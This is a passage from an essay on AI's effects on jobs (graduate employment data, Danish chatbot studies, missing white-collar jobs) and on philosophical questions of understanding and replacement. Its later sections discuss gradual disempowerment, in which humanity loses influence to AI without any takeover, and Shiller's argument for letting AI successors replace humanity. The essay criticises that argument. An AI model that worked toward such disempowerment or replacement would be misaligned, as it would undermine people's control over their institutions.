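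They found no sign of widespread job losses. Employment across the whole sample rose by about 6%, and even in the most exposed fifth of occupations it rose by about 4%. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment since November 2022 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment of these young workers in the more exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest, compared with 15% lower a year earlier. Older workers showed no comparable gap.

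The details fit AI as a cause fairly well. Firms hired fewer young people into exposed jobs rather than dismissing more of them. The decline was mostly in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them, while employment was level or rising where they use it to help with tasks. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that models are good at written knowledge, which is most of what a new graduate offers, and worse at what people learn on the job.

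Higher interest rates are the main rival explanation for the employment gap among young workers, since they discourage hiring and hit technology companies hard. But in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) found that the gap persisted when they left out technology firms and computer occupations, and that it kept widening long after rates peaked. Other doubts are harder to dismiss. The gap shrinks when they adjust for education, which could mean that something else is wrong with the job market for graduates, or that AI affects graduates most. Some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and the gap is larger in ADP's records than in national surveys. Estimates that account for each firm's overall hiring have also become more sensitive to the choice of method. The researchers present their findings as early signs, not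 as a measurement of AI's effect.

Rising unemployment among young people would be one sign that they can't get the jobs they trained for. SIEPR puts unemployment among new graduates at 5.6% in early 2026 and calls their job market the hardest in years. But Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no jump in government survey data for June, July and August 2026 compared with earlier summers. Recent graduates also had not lost ground significantly to older graduates or to young people without degrees. Counting those who wanted a job but had given up looking added nearly two percentage points to the rate but did not change the conclusion.

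Both findings can be true. A graduate who wanted to be a programmer but takes a warehouse job widens the gap in the ADP data twice, by making one group smaller and the other larger, but she is never unemployed. In the same data, employment of all 22- to 25-year-olds was only about 2% below its November 2022 level. Fortune reports that 42.5% of recent graduates are underemployed, which usually means working in a job that does not require a degree. Young people may therefore be losing a good start to their careers more than they are losing work altogether.

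### Danish workplaces with and without chatbots

Exposure ratings show which occupations AI could affect, but not which employers use it. Humlum and Vestergaard could study the effects of actual use because Statistics Denmark linked their survey to official records of every respondent's pay and hours. They used difference-in-differences, which compares changes over time between two groups. For example, if chatbot users' pay rose by 6% after ChatGPT's release and similar non-users' pay rose by 5.5%, the estimated effect would be half a percentage point. The comparison removes whatever affected both groups equally, such as inflation or a recession.

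By December 2024, the estimated effects of chatbots on pay and hours were close to zero, even for people who used them every day. The estimates were precise enough to rule out average effects of more than 2%. Chatbot users were somewhat more likely to have changed occupation, and the earnings of those who did grew 12 percentage points faster than other workers', but there were too few of them to raise the average.

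Young workers' employment in exposed occupations also fell in Denmark, but no faster at workplaces that encouraged chatbots than at those that did not. This seriously weakens the claim that chatbots caused the early decline, because firms that never adopted them should have had no reason to hire fewer beginners.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues point to some ways this kind of comparison can mislead. A firm might hire less because it expects AI to do the work next year. A firm without AI might lose business to a rival that uses it, and cut jobs as a result. Firms that adopt AI may be growing faster for other reasons, which would hide any job losses. The Danish data also end at a time when the best models could do less than an hour of skilled software work without help. They are good evidence against a large effect of chatbots in 2023 and 2024, but of little use for judging the agents of 2026.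 They don't cover the period since July 2025, in which the American gap widened by four points.

### The missing white-collar jobs

*1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a November 2026 report by the campaign group RAISE US and the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market. The report finds that the United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than if growth had continued as it did from 2005 to 2019. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The report attributes the shortfall to employers not hiring, which agrees with the ADP data. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job advertisements was 3% to 8% below its average for 2021 to 2026, but in the economy as a whole it had hardly changed.

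The figure of 1.5 million depends on how employment would otherwise have grown. Levanon's *Three Million Missing Jobs* uses a somewhat different group of sectors and estimates a shortfall of 3 million jobs, or about 8%, by extending the trend from 2015 to 2019, when employment in those sectors grew by 1.9% a year. Assuming growth of 1.4% a year instead reduces that shortfall by more than a million. The fall of 700,000 does not depend on a trend, but companies may have been correcting for heavy hiring during the pandemic. The report itself mentions this and higher interest rates as possible causes.

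To look for a wider effect, the Budget Lab at Yale and Brookings, a Washington research institute, tracked the mix of occupations in the US over the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. If AI were replacing people on a large scale, the most vulnerable occupations should have made up a shrinking share of all jobs, but the researchers found broad stability. That is good evidence against an AI jobs collapse by the summer of 2025, but the method could easily miss what Brynjolfsson and colleagues found. If workers aged 22 to 25 make up 8% of an occupation, losing 19% of them shrinks the occupation by only 1.5%.

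SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026) describes a survey of 1,250 American workers that the sociologist Jeffrey Dixon commissioned in the summer of 2026. About 3% said they had lost a job because of AI since 2023, 6% said they had got a kind of job that did not exist before AI, and 9% credited AI with a promotion. The 3% is a small share, but in a workforce of around 160 million it would be nearly 5 million people. The survey can't give a full count of lost jobs, because many people never find out why they lost a job, and nobody can report losing a job that an employer decided not to advertise.

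So far, these figures show nothing like the 10% to 20% unemployment that Amodei said was possible by 2030. They do suggest that mass layoffs are the wrong sign to watch for. A company can shrink a department considerably in five years by not replacing people who leave, which hurts the people it would otherwise have hired.

### Early-career mathematicians

In mathematics the first of the four steps is no longer in doubt, because models have proved theorems that the best specialists could not. Universities need not employ fewer mathematicians as a result, because theorems don't have customers as reports do. Universities employ mathematicians largely to teach, and would still need someone to teach calculus to engineering students even if proofs became almost free. Governments fund research for reasons that depend on what they think mathematics is for.

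Young mathematicians have more reason to worry than established professors, who already have permanent posts. Committees choose among young mathematicians mainly by the theorems they have proved, and they can learn less about a candidate from that record if a model could have produced it. If universities respond by hiring more slowly, people who have not yet been hired will lose out, as they generally have in occupations exposed to AI. Even mathematicians who keep their posts may find that models have solved the problems they had hoped to spend their lives on.

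### Whether people will do the new work

Economists who doubt that AI will cause lasting unemployment usually appeal to history. Machines have taken over most of the work people did two centuries ago, yet most adults still have jobs because new kinds of work appeared. In this process, which economists call reinstatement, a technology removes some tasks and creates others in which people have the advantage. Brynjolfsson and colleagues write that the "generality of human capability" kept people employed through earlier waves of innovation and let their wages rise. A weaver replaced by a loom, for example, could become a railway clerk, a job the loom could not do.

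AI shows some signs of this. The Danish workers who review chatbots' output are doing work that did not exist in 2021, and so are many of the 6% in Dixon's survey. Brookings' *Traditional labor market data isn’t keeping up with jobs* argues that official data struggle to capture work that new technologies create, so there may be more such jobs than the statistics record. Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues at the consulting firm McKinsey estimate in *Workforce in motion* (2026) that the US could create more jobs in the next decade than automation removes. They expect much of the growth in healthcare, construction and management.

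Under their forecast, about 11 million workers might have to change occupation, with a range of 6 million to 16 million. Only one in seven could do so with little or no retraining, and about 85% of the growing jobs require a certificate or other credential. A shortage of nurses, for example, does not guarantee a new job for a 55-year-old office administrator.

The reply to the economists starts from their own explanation. If people kept finding work because they could learn anything while machines could not, then a machine that generalises removes the reason. Workers displaced by earlier machines could move to new tasks partly because a machine such as a loom could not be retrained to do them. With a general-purpose model, an employer can ask whether it could learn the new task too. Checking AI output is an obvious candidate, since software already checks proofs and leading models can recognise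 machine-written text better than most readers can.

Economists argue from comparative advantage that people would still have work even if AI were better than them at everything. Computing power would be limited, so it would be most profitable to use AI where its lead was greatest and leave the rest to people. This argument is sound, but it doesn't show that the work would pay well. If a model can do an hour's worth of some new job for $5, few employers will pay a person much more than $5 an hour for it unless customers want a human. In *Import AI 464*, a newsletter on AI research, Clark (2026) presents the rising scores on the Remote Labor Index as a contest of this kind, between what AI can do and where people still have the advantage.

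The reply is strongest for work done on a computer. A language model that can learn any office task still can't lift a patient or fix a roof, so healthcare and construction would be safer until robots improve. The reply also assumes that a model's abilities spread to new tasks quickly and reliably, but models' uneven results on freelance projects suggest that this doesn't always happen. Employment data from the past four years can't settle the matter, because models needed a person's help with most jobs in that period and both sides would have predicted roughly what happened.

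Whether capable models replace workers depends largely on whether people can learn new work faster than models do. Someone who spends two years qualifying for a new occupation has to guess what models will be able to do when they finish. On the Remote Labor Index, the best score rose more than sixfold in nine months.

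## Philosophical disputes about what replacing a human means

Even when philosophers accept the same facts about AI models, they disagree about whether a chatbot could be somebody's friend and whether it would be bad if AI systems took humanity's place. Payroll records and surveys can show whether people are losing jobs, but they cannot settle these questions, because the answers depend on what "understand" and "replace" mean and on what people have reason to value.

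### Searle's Chinese room

Many people doubt that computers can replace humans because they think computers don't understand anything. The American philosopher John Searle gave the best-known argument for this in 1980, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* sets it out in detail. Searle imagined himself locked in a room with boxes of Chinese symbols and a rule book in English. People outside push questions in Chinese under the door. By following the rules, he sends back answers so good that they take him for a Chinese speaker, though he doesn't understand a word. The argument runs:

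1. If running the right program were enough to understand Chinese, anyone who ran it would understand Chinese.
2. Searle could run the program without understanding Chinese.
3. Therefore, running a program is not enough for understanding.

Searle's explanation was that a program responds only to the shapes of symbols, while a mind knows what they mean.

The most common reply is that Searle is only one part of a larger system, like the processor in a computer, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the rule book and do all the work in his head. He would then be the whole system, but he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

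The philosopher David Cole has a better reply. Suppose someone asks in Chinese what the person in the room had for breakfast. The answer would come from the program rather than Searle's memory, so it would not be his. If the program creates any understanding, that understanding belongs to a mind distinct from Searle's, and his ignorance of Chinese is not evidence about that mind. Searle has therefore not ruled out such a mind, though Cole's reply doesn't establish that one exists.

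Other critics think the story is convincing only because people picture it wrongly. Running even a small language model such as Llama 3.2 1B takes roughly 2.5 billion operations per token. If Searle did one every second without sleeping, he would need 78 years to produce a single token. The psychologist Steven Pinker compares the room to someone waving a magnet in the dark. The waving makes electromagnetic waves, but far too slowly for anyone to see light. The darkness doesn't refute the theory that light consists of such waves. The philosopher Tim Maudlin objects that speed is irrelevant to understanding. If aliens thought a thousand times faster than humans, humans would still understand their own languages.

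### The octopus and "stochastic parrots"

Searle was arguing against programs with hand-written rules, such as one that answered questions about stories set in restaurants. In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied similar reasoning to language models. They imagined two people on separate islands who send each other messages through an undersea cable. As *Agentic Large Language Models* recounts, a very intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns the statistical patterns in the messages, and eventually impersonates one of the two. It manages small talk. But when the other islander is attacked by a bear and asks how to defend herself with some sticks, the octopus has no useful advice, because it has never come across a bear or a stick. Bender and Koller's argument is roughly this:

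1. Meaning is a connection between language and something outside it, such as objects or a speaker's intentions.
2. Developers train language models only on language.
3. Nobody can learn a connection from one end of it.
4. Therefore, a language model cannot learn meaning, however large it becomes.

If they are right, more parameters and lower log-perplexity will never produce understanding.

Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) gave this view its slogan in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. They describe a language model as a system that stitches together pieces of language according to how they combine in its training data, "without any reference to meaning". Readers think otherwise, they explain, because people interpret language by forming a picture of the writer's beliefs and intentions, even if there is no writer. This is consistent with users having confided in ELIZA.

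The claim that nobody can learn how words relate to the world from words alone is open to doubt, because people write about the world and their text reflects some of its structure. Someone who had only a country's railway timetables could use the journey times to draw a rough map of its towns without seeing them. The claim that models are trained only on text is also out of date, since developers now train many of them on pictures and sound too. Bender and Koller could still reply that the person drawing the map doesn't know what a town is.

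### What models represent internally

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) argue that language models represent the world. One of their main examples is Othello-GPT, a model that other researchers trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello, such as "F5 D6 C3". Nobody gave the model the rules or told it there was a board, but it still learned to produce legal moves. There are far too many possible games for it to have memorised them.

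The researchers then trained a separate program, called a probe, to predict from the model's internal activity whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty. The probe was wrong only 1.7% of the time. But the model might have stored only the list of moves, and the probe might have computed the board from it. To rule that out, the researchers changed the internal activity to represent a different board. The model's moves then suited the altered board, so it must have been using the information about the board in its internal activity.

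This is strong evidence against the parrots paper's claim that a model's text is not grounded in "any model of the world", but weaker evidence about understanding in general. The moves of an Othello game determine the whole board, whereas no amount of text determines everything about a patient or a marriage. Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that models have internal representations but leave open whether they have beliefs and desires.

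Functionalists, who define mental states by what they do, can accept such findings as evidence of understanding. For Searle, a representation of the board would just be more symbols. The disagreement is partly about what "understanding" means, and *Large Language Models* (2023) argues that critics of the models seldom explain what "real" understanding is. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) proposes distinguishing functional understanding, the ability to use information appropriately across tasks, from human-like understanding, which also involves a body and experience. On this view, models have a good deal of functional understanding but no human-like understanding.

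### Whether replacing someone takes understanding

People often go straight from the claim that models don't understand to the claim that they can't replace anyone:

1. Language models do not understand what they write.
2. Nobody can do a person's work without understanding it.
3. Therefore, language models cannot replace people.

Even if Searle is right that models understand nothing, a publisher that needs an accurate and readable translation can stop paying a translator if a model supplies one. If the lack of understanding leads to bad translations, the publisher will keep the translator, but the reason will be the mistakes. Searle's argument is compatible with this, since he did not deny that computers could usefully simulate human abilities.

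In *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, the mathematician Cohn (2026) challenges the idea that a customer needs only the output. Cohn argues that understanding and usefulness are inseparable, because people who lack crucial understanding can't work out what they need to know. A client may ask the wrong question and get a correct but useless answer. This is a good reason for someone to understand the problem, but that could be the client, an adviser or, if functional understanding is enough, a model. By this argument, an adviser is harder to replace than a translator whose client already knows what to ask for.

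The argument is stronger for roles in which people care who or what fills them. Someone who confides in a friend wants the friend to care about her, and a perfect imitation of caring would not give her that. A defendant is entitled to a judge who can answer for the decision, and Weizenbaum, ELIZA's creator, thought it would be wrong to hand such decisions to a computer even if it could make them. Similarly, a witness vouches for what she saw and can go to prison for lying.

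Being a judge or a witness may depend more on accountability than on understanding. Bender, Gebru and colleagues suggest asking whether a system, or the organisation that deploys it, is accountable for the truth of what it produces. A court could take responsibility for a program's rulings, and security cameras already do some of the work of witnesses without understanding what they record. Friendship is the clearest case in which a mind is essential, but a lonely person may talk to a chatbot instead and be satisfied. The argument from understanding therefore has little bearing on the loss of jobs. It applies to the loss of roles, where it can show what people would give up but not that they will refuse to do so.

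### One general intelligence or many skills

If models have a single general intelligence, every improvement in it threatens all mental work at once. If they have a large collection of separate skills, some occupations could be safe for decades after others have gone. Pachocki's view that training methods harness one underlying intelligence is close to the first position. The case for it is:

1. Models do well on tasks whose answers were not in their training data.
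2. Models that do well on one such task usually do well on others.
3. A single general ability would explain both facts.
4. Therefore, models probably have a single general ability.

The evidence for the first two claims is good, but psychologists found a gap in this reasoning more than a century ago. In 1904 Charles Spearman noticed that pupils who did well in one school subject tended to do well in the rest, and inferred that they differed in general intelligence. Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that separate skills could produce the same pattern. Imagine 100 skills that have nothing to do with each other, and tests that each draw equally on 60 of them, chosen at random. Two such tests will share 36 skills on average, so

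correlation between the tests = 36/60 = 0.6

Anyone who saw only the scores might infer a general ability, though the example contains none.

In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), Beckmann and Queloz argue that research into the internal workings of language models makes it increasingly hard to believe that they merely imitate patterns. But they add that models, unlike people, use many different mechanisms in parallel. For example, Anthropic researchers found in 2025 that when one of the company's models added 36 and 59, one pathway estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit.

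A collection of skills could still be general enough to replace people in their jobs. Human intelligence may be a collection too, and an employer has no reason to care whether one mechanism or a thousand produced a report. How easily a model can acquire another skill matters more. The AI researcher François Chollet defined intelligence in 2019 as efficiency in learning new skills. By that definition, a model that learned from trillions of tokens could be extremely skilful without being very intelligent. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, likewise report that models solve tasks once thought to require humanlike cognition, while their failures reveal differences from it.

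### Whether "human-level" is a single threshold

People who expect AI to replace humans suddenly often reason that its ability is rising towards a human level, that enough scale will take it past that level, and that machines will then be able to replace people. This argument requires ability to be a single quantity, with one value for all humans.

"Human-level" could refer to a typical adult, a competent professional or the best specialist alive, and their abilities in mathematics are very far apart. Models' abilities are also uneven. They can prove theorems that specialists had failed to prove, but they still fail at most freelance projects. An average score hides this unevenness. A system that scores 90 out of 100 on each of ten abilities has the same average as one that scores 100 on nine and 0 on the tenth, but the second system can't do a job that requires all ten.

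Researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a more useful scheme in 2023. It rates a system's performance against that of skilled adults, from below the median to better than everyone, and separately rates the range of tasks the system can do. Under this scheme, a chess program can be superhuman but narrow, and a chatbot can be general but mediocre.

The best defence of the term "human-level" is that a vague boundary can still be real. Nobody can say how many hairs a man must lose to be bald, but some men are bald. If AI ever beats the best people at everything, it will be past human level by any definition. But many people could lose their jobs long before then, because each job has its own threshold, which also depends on price. The term is therefore a poor guide to job losses. It is more useful for thinking about people's standing, although they also lose that one field at a time.

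### Turing's "heads in the sand" objection

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), which introduced the imitation game, Turing answered nine objections to the idea of thinking machines. One, which he called "Heads in the Sand", was that the consequences of machines thinking would be too dreadful, so we should hope and believe that they can't. Turing connected this objection with the wish to believe that humans are superior to the rest of creation. He suspected that it was strongest among intellectual people, who value thinking more highly than others do. He thought it wasn't substantial enough to need refuting, and that consolation would be more appropriate.

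As an argument about what machines can do, it is hopeless, because dreadful things are often possible. But the people who feel this way may be worried about something else:

1. Human beings matter because they are the most able minds on Earth.
2. Machines are becoming more able than human beings.
3. Therefore, human beings will matter less.

The obvious reply is that a person's worth never depended on being the most able. Almost nobody is the best at anything. If ability determined worth, a brilliant mathematician's life would count for more than a cleaner's, and a newborn baby's would hardly count at all. Few people think this way about other humans.

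People often justify the way they treat animals by pointing to human intelligence. Someone who says that AI's greater intelligence would not entitle it to treat humans badly can't consistently use intelligence alone to justify farming pigs. They need another ground for human worth, such as the capacity to suffer, which pigs share, or membership of the human species, which seems arbitrary to many philosophers.

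If the reply is right, people keep their worth even if machines become more able than they are. Losing their status as the most able minds can still hurt, as research on identity threat suggests.

### The Fields medallists' declaration

Mathematicians had to face this loss in 2026. Buckmaster called the Navier–Stokes result a "Deep Blue–Kasparov moment", after the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, in a statement quoted in *After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026). Three days after OpenAI's announcement, Tao published a declaration that he and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, had signed (*A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, 2026). It had over 7,000 signatures within a week, according to *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026).

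The medallists accept that AI can solve major problems. Their objection is about what the solutions are for:

1. The main goal of mathematics is understanding.
2. Solving a famous problem used to be a reliable sign of new understanding, because people needed new ideas to do it.
3. AI companies treat solutions as the goal and can produce them faster than anyone can absorb them.
4. Therefore, the companies' work may damage mathematics even when every answer is correct.

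The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede explain how an answer can come without understanding. They distinguish a logical proof, which a computer can check step by step, from an intelligible one, which gives people ideas they can use elsewhere. In the past, nobody could write a hugely complicated logical proof without grasping the ideas behind it. AI can produce the first kind without the second, and De Toffoli and Duede argue that a problem isn't really solved until it has both kinds of proof. They still see value in computer-checked proofs, because a brilliant idea without a complete proof can also hold a field back.

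Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, agrees with much of the declaration but not with its ranking of goals. Some mathematicians want to understand and solve problems as a means to that end. Others, including Gowers, want to solve problems and value understanding mainly because it helps. He does agree that people learn from attempts that fail. At about 11 he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem by taking differences between cubes, then differences between those differences:

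1, 8, 27, 64, 125 → 7, 19, 37, 61 → 12, 18, 24 → 6, 6

The last row is constant, and something similar happens with every higher power. This didn't prove the theorem, but it helped him understand the topic much better when he met it later.

Gowers's group at Cambridge was trying to make computers prove interesting theorems by working out how humans do it. Language models then proved such theorems without that understanding, and the group lost one of its main reasons for existing.

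In reply to the declaration, Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, argued that standards of understanding change. The classification of finite simple groups, a human proof spread over thousands of pages, was already too much for any one mathematician to absorb fully. Nguyen argued that it may take many mathematicians to interpret an AI's proof, but that the same can be true of a human proof.

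The declaration offers only limited reassurance about human standing. Even if understanding is what counts, future models may prove theorems and also explain them better than any professor. But a model can't understand a theorem for somebody else, just as nobody can get fit by paying another person to exercise. People would therefore still have a reason to study mathematics, even if models were better at it.

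### Achievement and meaning without work

Losing a job can mean losing a source of achievement as well as a salary. The philosophers John Danaher and Sven Nyholm argued in 2021 that automation creates "achievement gaps", because a person achieves something only if her own effort and skill bring it about. A doctor who reads the diagnosis of a rare disease off a screen has achieved very little compared with one who finds it after weeks of tests, though the patient benefits just as much.

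A more general argument begins with the claim that people find meaning in making a difference to others. If machines did everything useful better and more cheaply, human effort would make no difference, so people would lose this source of meaning.

In *The Grasshopper* (1978), the philosopher Bernard Suits imagined a society with no useful work left and concluded that people there would play games. He defined playing a game as a voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles. A golfer could carry the ball to the hole, but then she wouldn't be playing golf. De Toffoli and Duede cite the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's similar point that the process of playing matters as well as winning, so a player can achieve something by playing Go well even if she loses. Machines don't threaten the value of playing, because two friends can still have a good game of chess even if a computer can play it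 perfectly.

But medicine and engineering aren't games. A researcher who spends her life looking for a cure cares whether patients recover, and she would have to be rather selfish to wish that a machine had not found it first. For a similar reason, De Toffoli and Duede refuse to treat mathematics as a game, which they call an unnecessary retreat. Suits was uneasy too, and imagined that some people in his utopia would find life worthless once they realised they were only playing.

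A better answer is that the value of some useful acts depends on who does them. A child wants her own father to come to the school play, and a meal cooked by a friend means more to a grieving widow than a better one made by a machine. People would keep this source of meaning even if they lost their jobs, though someone with family and friends would find it more easily than someone whose only close ties were at work. These arguments therefore concern the loss of roles as well as jobs, and losing a role can be worse.

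### Gradual disempowerment

The displacement of humanity usually brings to mind a machine that seizes power. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose control without any such event:

1. Economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well, partly because they need people's work and participation.
2. AI will become a more competitive substitute for people in almost all of these functions.
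3. Institutions that no longer need people will have less reason to serve them, and people will have less power to make them do so.
4. Therefore, humanity could permanently lose its influence even if no AI system ever tries to take it.

In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Most people have money to spend because someone needs their work. If AI did that work, the money would go elsewhere. A state funded by taxes on AI companies would also have less reason to listen to its citizens than one funded by taxes on their wages.

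Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. Suppose people receive all of an economy's income at first, and that their income then grows by 2% a year while the economy grows by 10%. After 30 years they would be about 80% richer, but their share would have fallen to

(1.02/1.10)^30 ≈ 0.10

or 10%. They might live well and still have little say in what the economy produced. Absolute disempowerment would be much worse, because people would no longer be able to afford necessities such as food and energy once AI systems had outbid them for land and power.

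*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption. If it stalled while institutions still needed people for a fifth of their work, people would keep some bargaining power. Another objection is that institutions serve many people whose work they don't need. Pensioners, for example, have a great deal of political influence because they vote and own property. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that pensioners live in societies that still depend on other people's work, so their case doesn't show what would happen if nobody's work were needed.

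Countries with oil offer a partial test, because their governments can fund themselves with revenue that takes few workers to produce. The political scientist Michael Ross found in 2001 that oil-rich countries tended to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over much longer periods and reported in 2011 that oil had not generally made them less democratic. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. The dispute suggests that strong institutions may survive when a state needs its citizens' taxes less, but even oil states need people as soldiers, officials and police, while the state that Kulveit and colleagues describe does not.

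### AI successors

Some people think the end of human dominance, or even of humanity, could be a good thing. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in 1988 of intelligent machines as humanity's "mind children". In 2017 the philosopher Derek Shiller gave a more careful argument, which is roughly:

1. People have a strong reason to make the future much better if it costs them comparatively little.
2. Artificial beings could one day have much better lives than humans.
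3. Replacing humanity with such beings could cost living people comparatively little.
4. Therefore, people would have a strong reason to let such beings replace humanity.

This makes the question of whether machines have minds far more important than it is for jobs, where a publisher can ignore it. If the successors had no experiences, the future would contain nobody whose life went well or badly, however impressive its science. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that desires also matter, since one way to harm a being is to frustrate what it wants. They leave open whether language models want anything.

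The philosopher G. A. Cohen's defence of conservatism supports an objection to replacing humans even if their successors would have good lives. Cohen argued that people have reason to preserve valuable things that exist, and not merely to maximise value. Parents wouldn't exchange their daughter for a happier and cleverer child. Similarly, someone may want humanity to continue without thinking it is the best possible species. Supporters of successors can reply that every generation is replaced by its children, who often reject its values. But children don't usually bring human life to an end, and most people would think it very bad to lose all later human generations.

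Someone who accepts Shiller's argument still has good reason to oppose gradual disempowerment. Competition between firms would favour cheap and profitable systems, which might not be the ones with the best lives. Kulveit and colleagues imagine an economy that ends up devoted to building vast computers for calculations irrelevant to any human goal. Unless those systems had good lives of their own, such an economy would be a poor successor by Shiller's standard as well.

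### Replacement as a human choice

Only people can dismiss a translator or appoint a model as a judge, and they could choose not to. Some critics conclude that replacement is something people and firms do, not a property of models, and that it's therefore a mistake to fear the technology. The Fields medallists take a similar view of mathematics, writing that the outcome will largely depend on the people who control AI.

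The best reply is that a choice can be real and still be very hard to make alone. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms that insist on close human oversight to lose out to firms that don't. Here are some invented annual profits for one of two competing firms:

| | Its rival keeps its staff | Its rival automates |
|---|---|---|
| The firm keeps its staff | $10 million | $4 million |
| The firm automates | $14 million | $7 million |

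The firm earns more if it automates, whatever its rival does. The same is true for the rival, so both automate and earn $7 million each, although they would have earned $10 million each if neither had. A manager who says she had no choice is exaggerating, but she may be right that refusing would have ruined the firm without saving the jobs.

A government can change this by charging each firm $5 million for automating. The figures in the bottom row would then fall to $9 million and $2 million, and keeping the staff would be more profitable in both cases. However, customers might prefer the lower prices that automation brings, foreign competitors might not pay the charge, and companies that have grown rich from AI could lobby against it. These are serious obstacles, but countries have restricted profitable practices before, including child labour.

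The objection is therefore right that models alone don't determine who loses a job or a role, but the decision often belongs to voters and governments more than to any one employer. The same is true of whether humanity as a whole is replaced, as long as people still control their institutions. But these decisions can't preserve people's standing relative to models in ability. A university can keep all its mathematicians, for example, but that won't make them better than the models at proving theorems.
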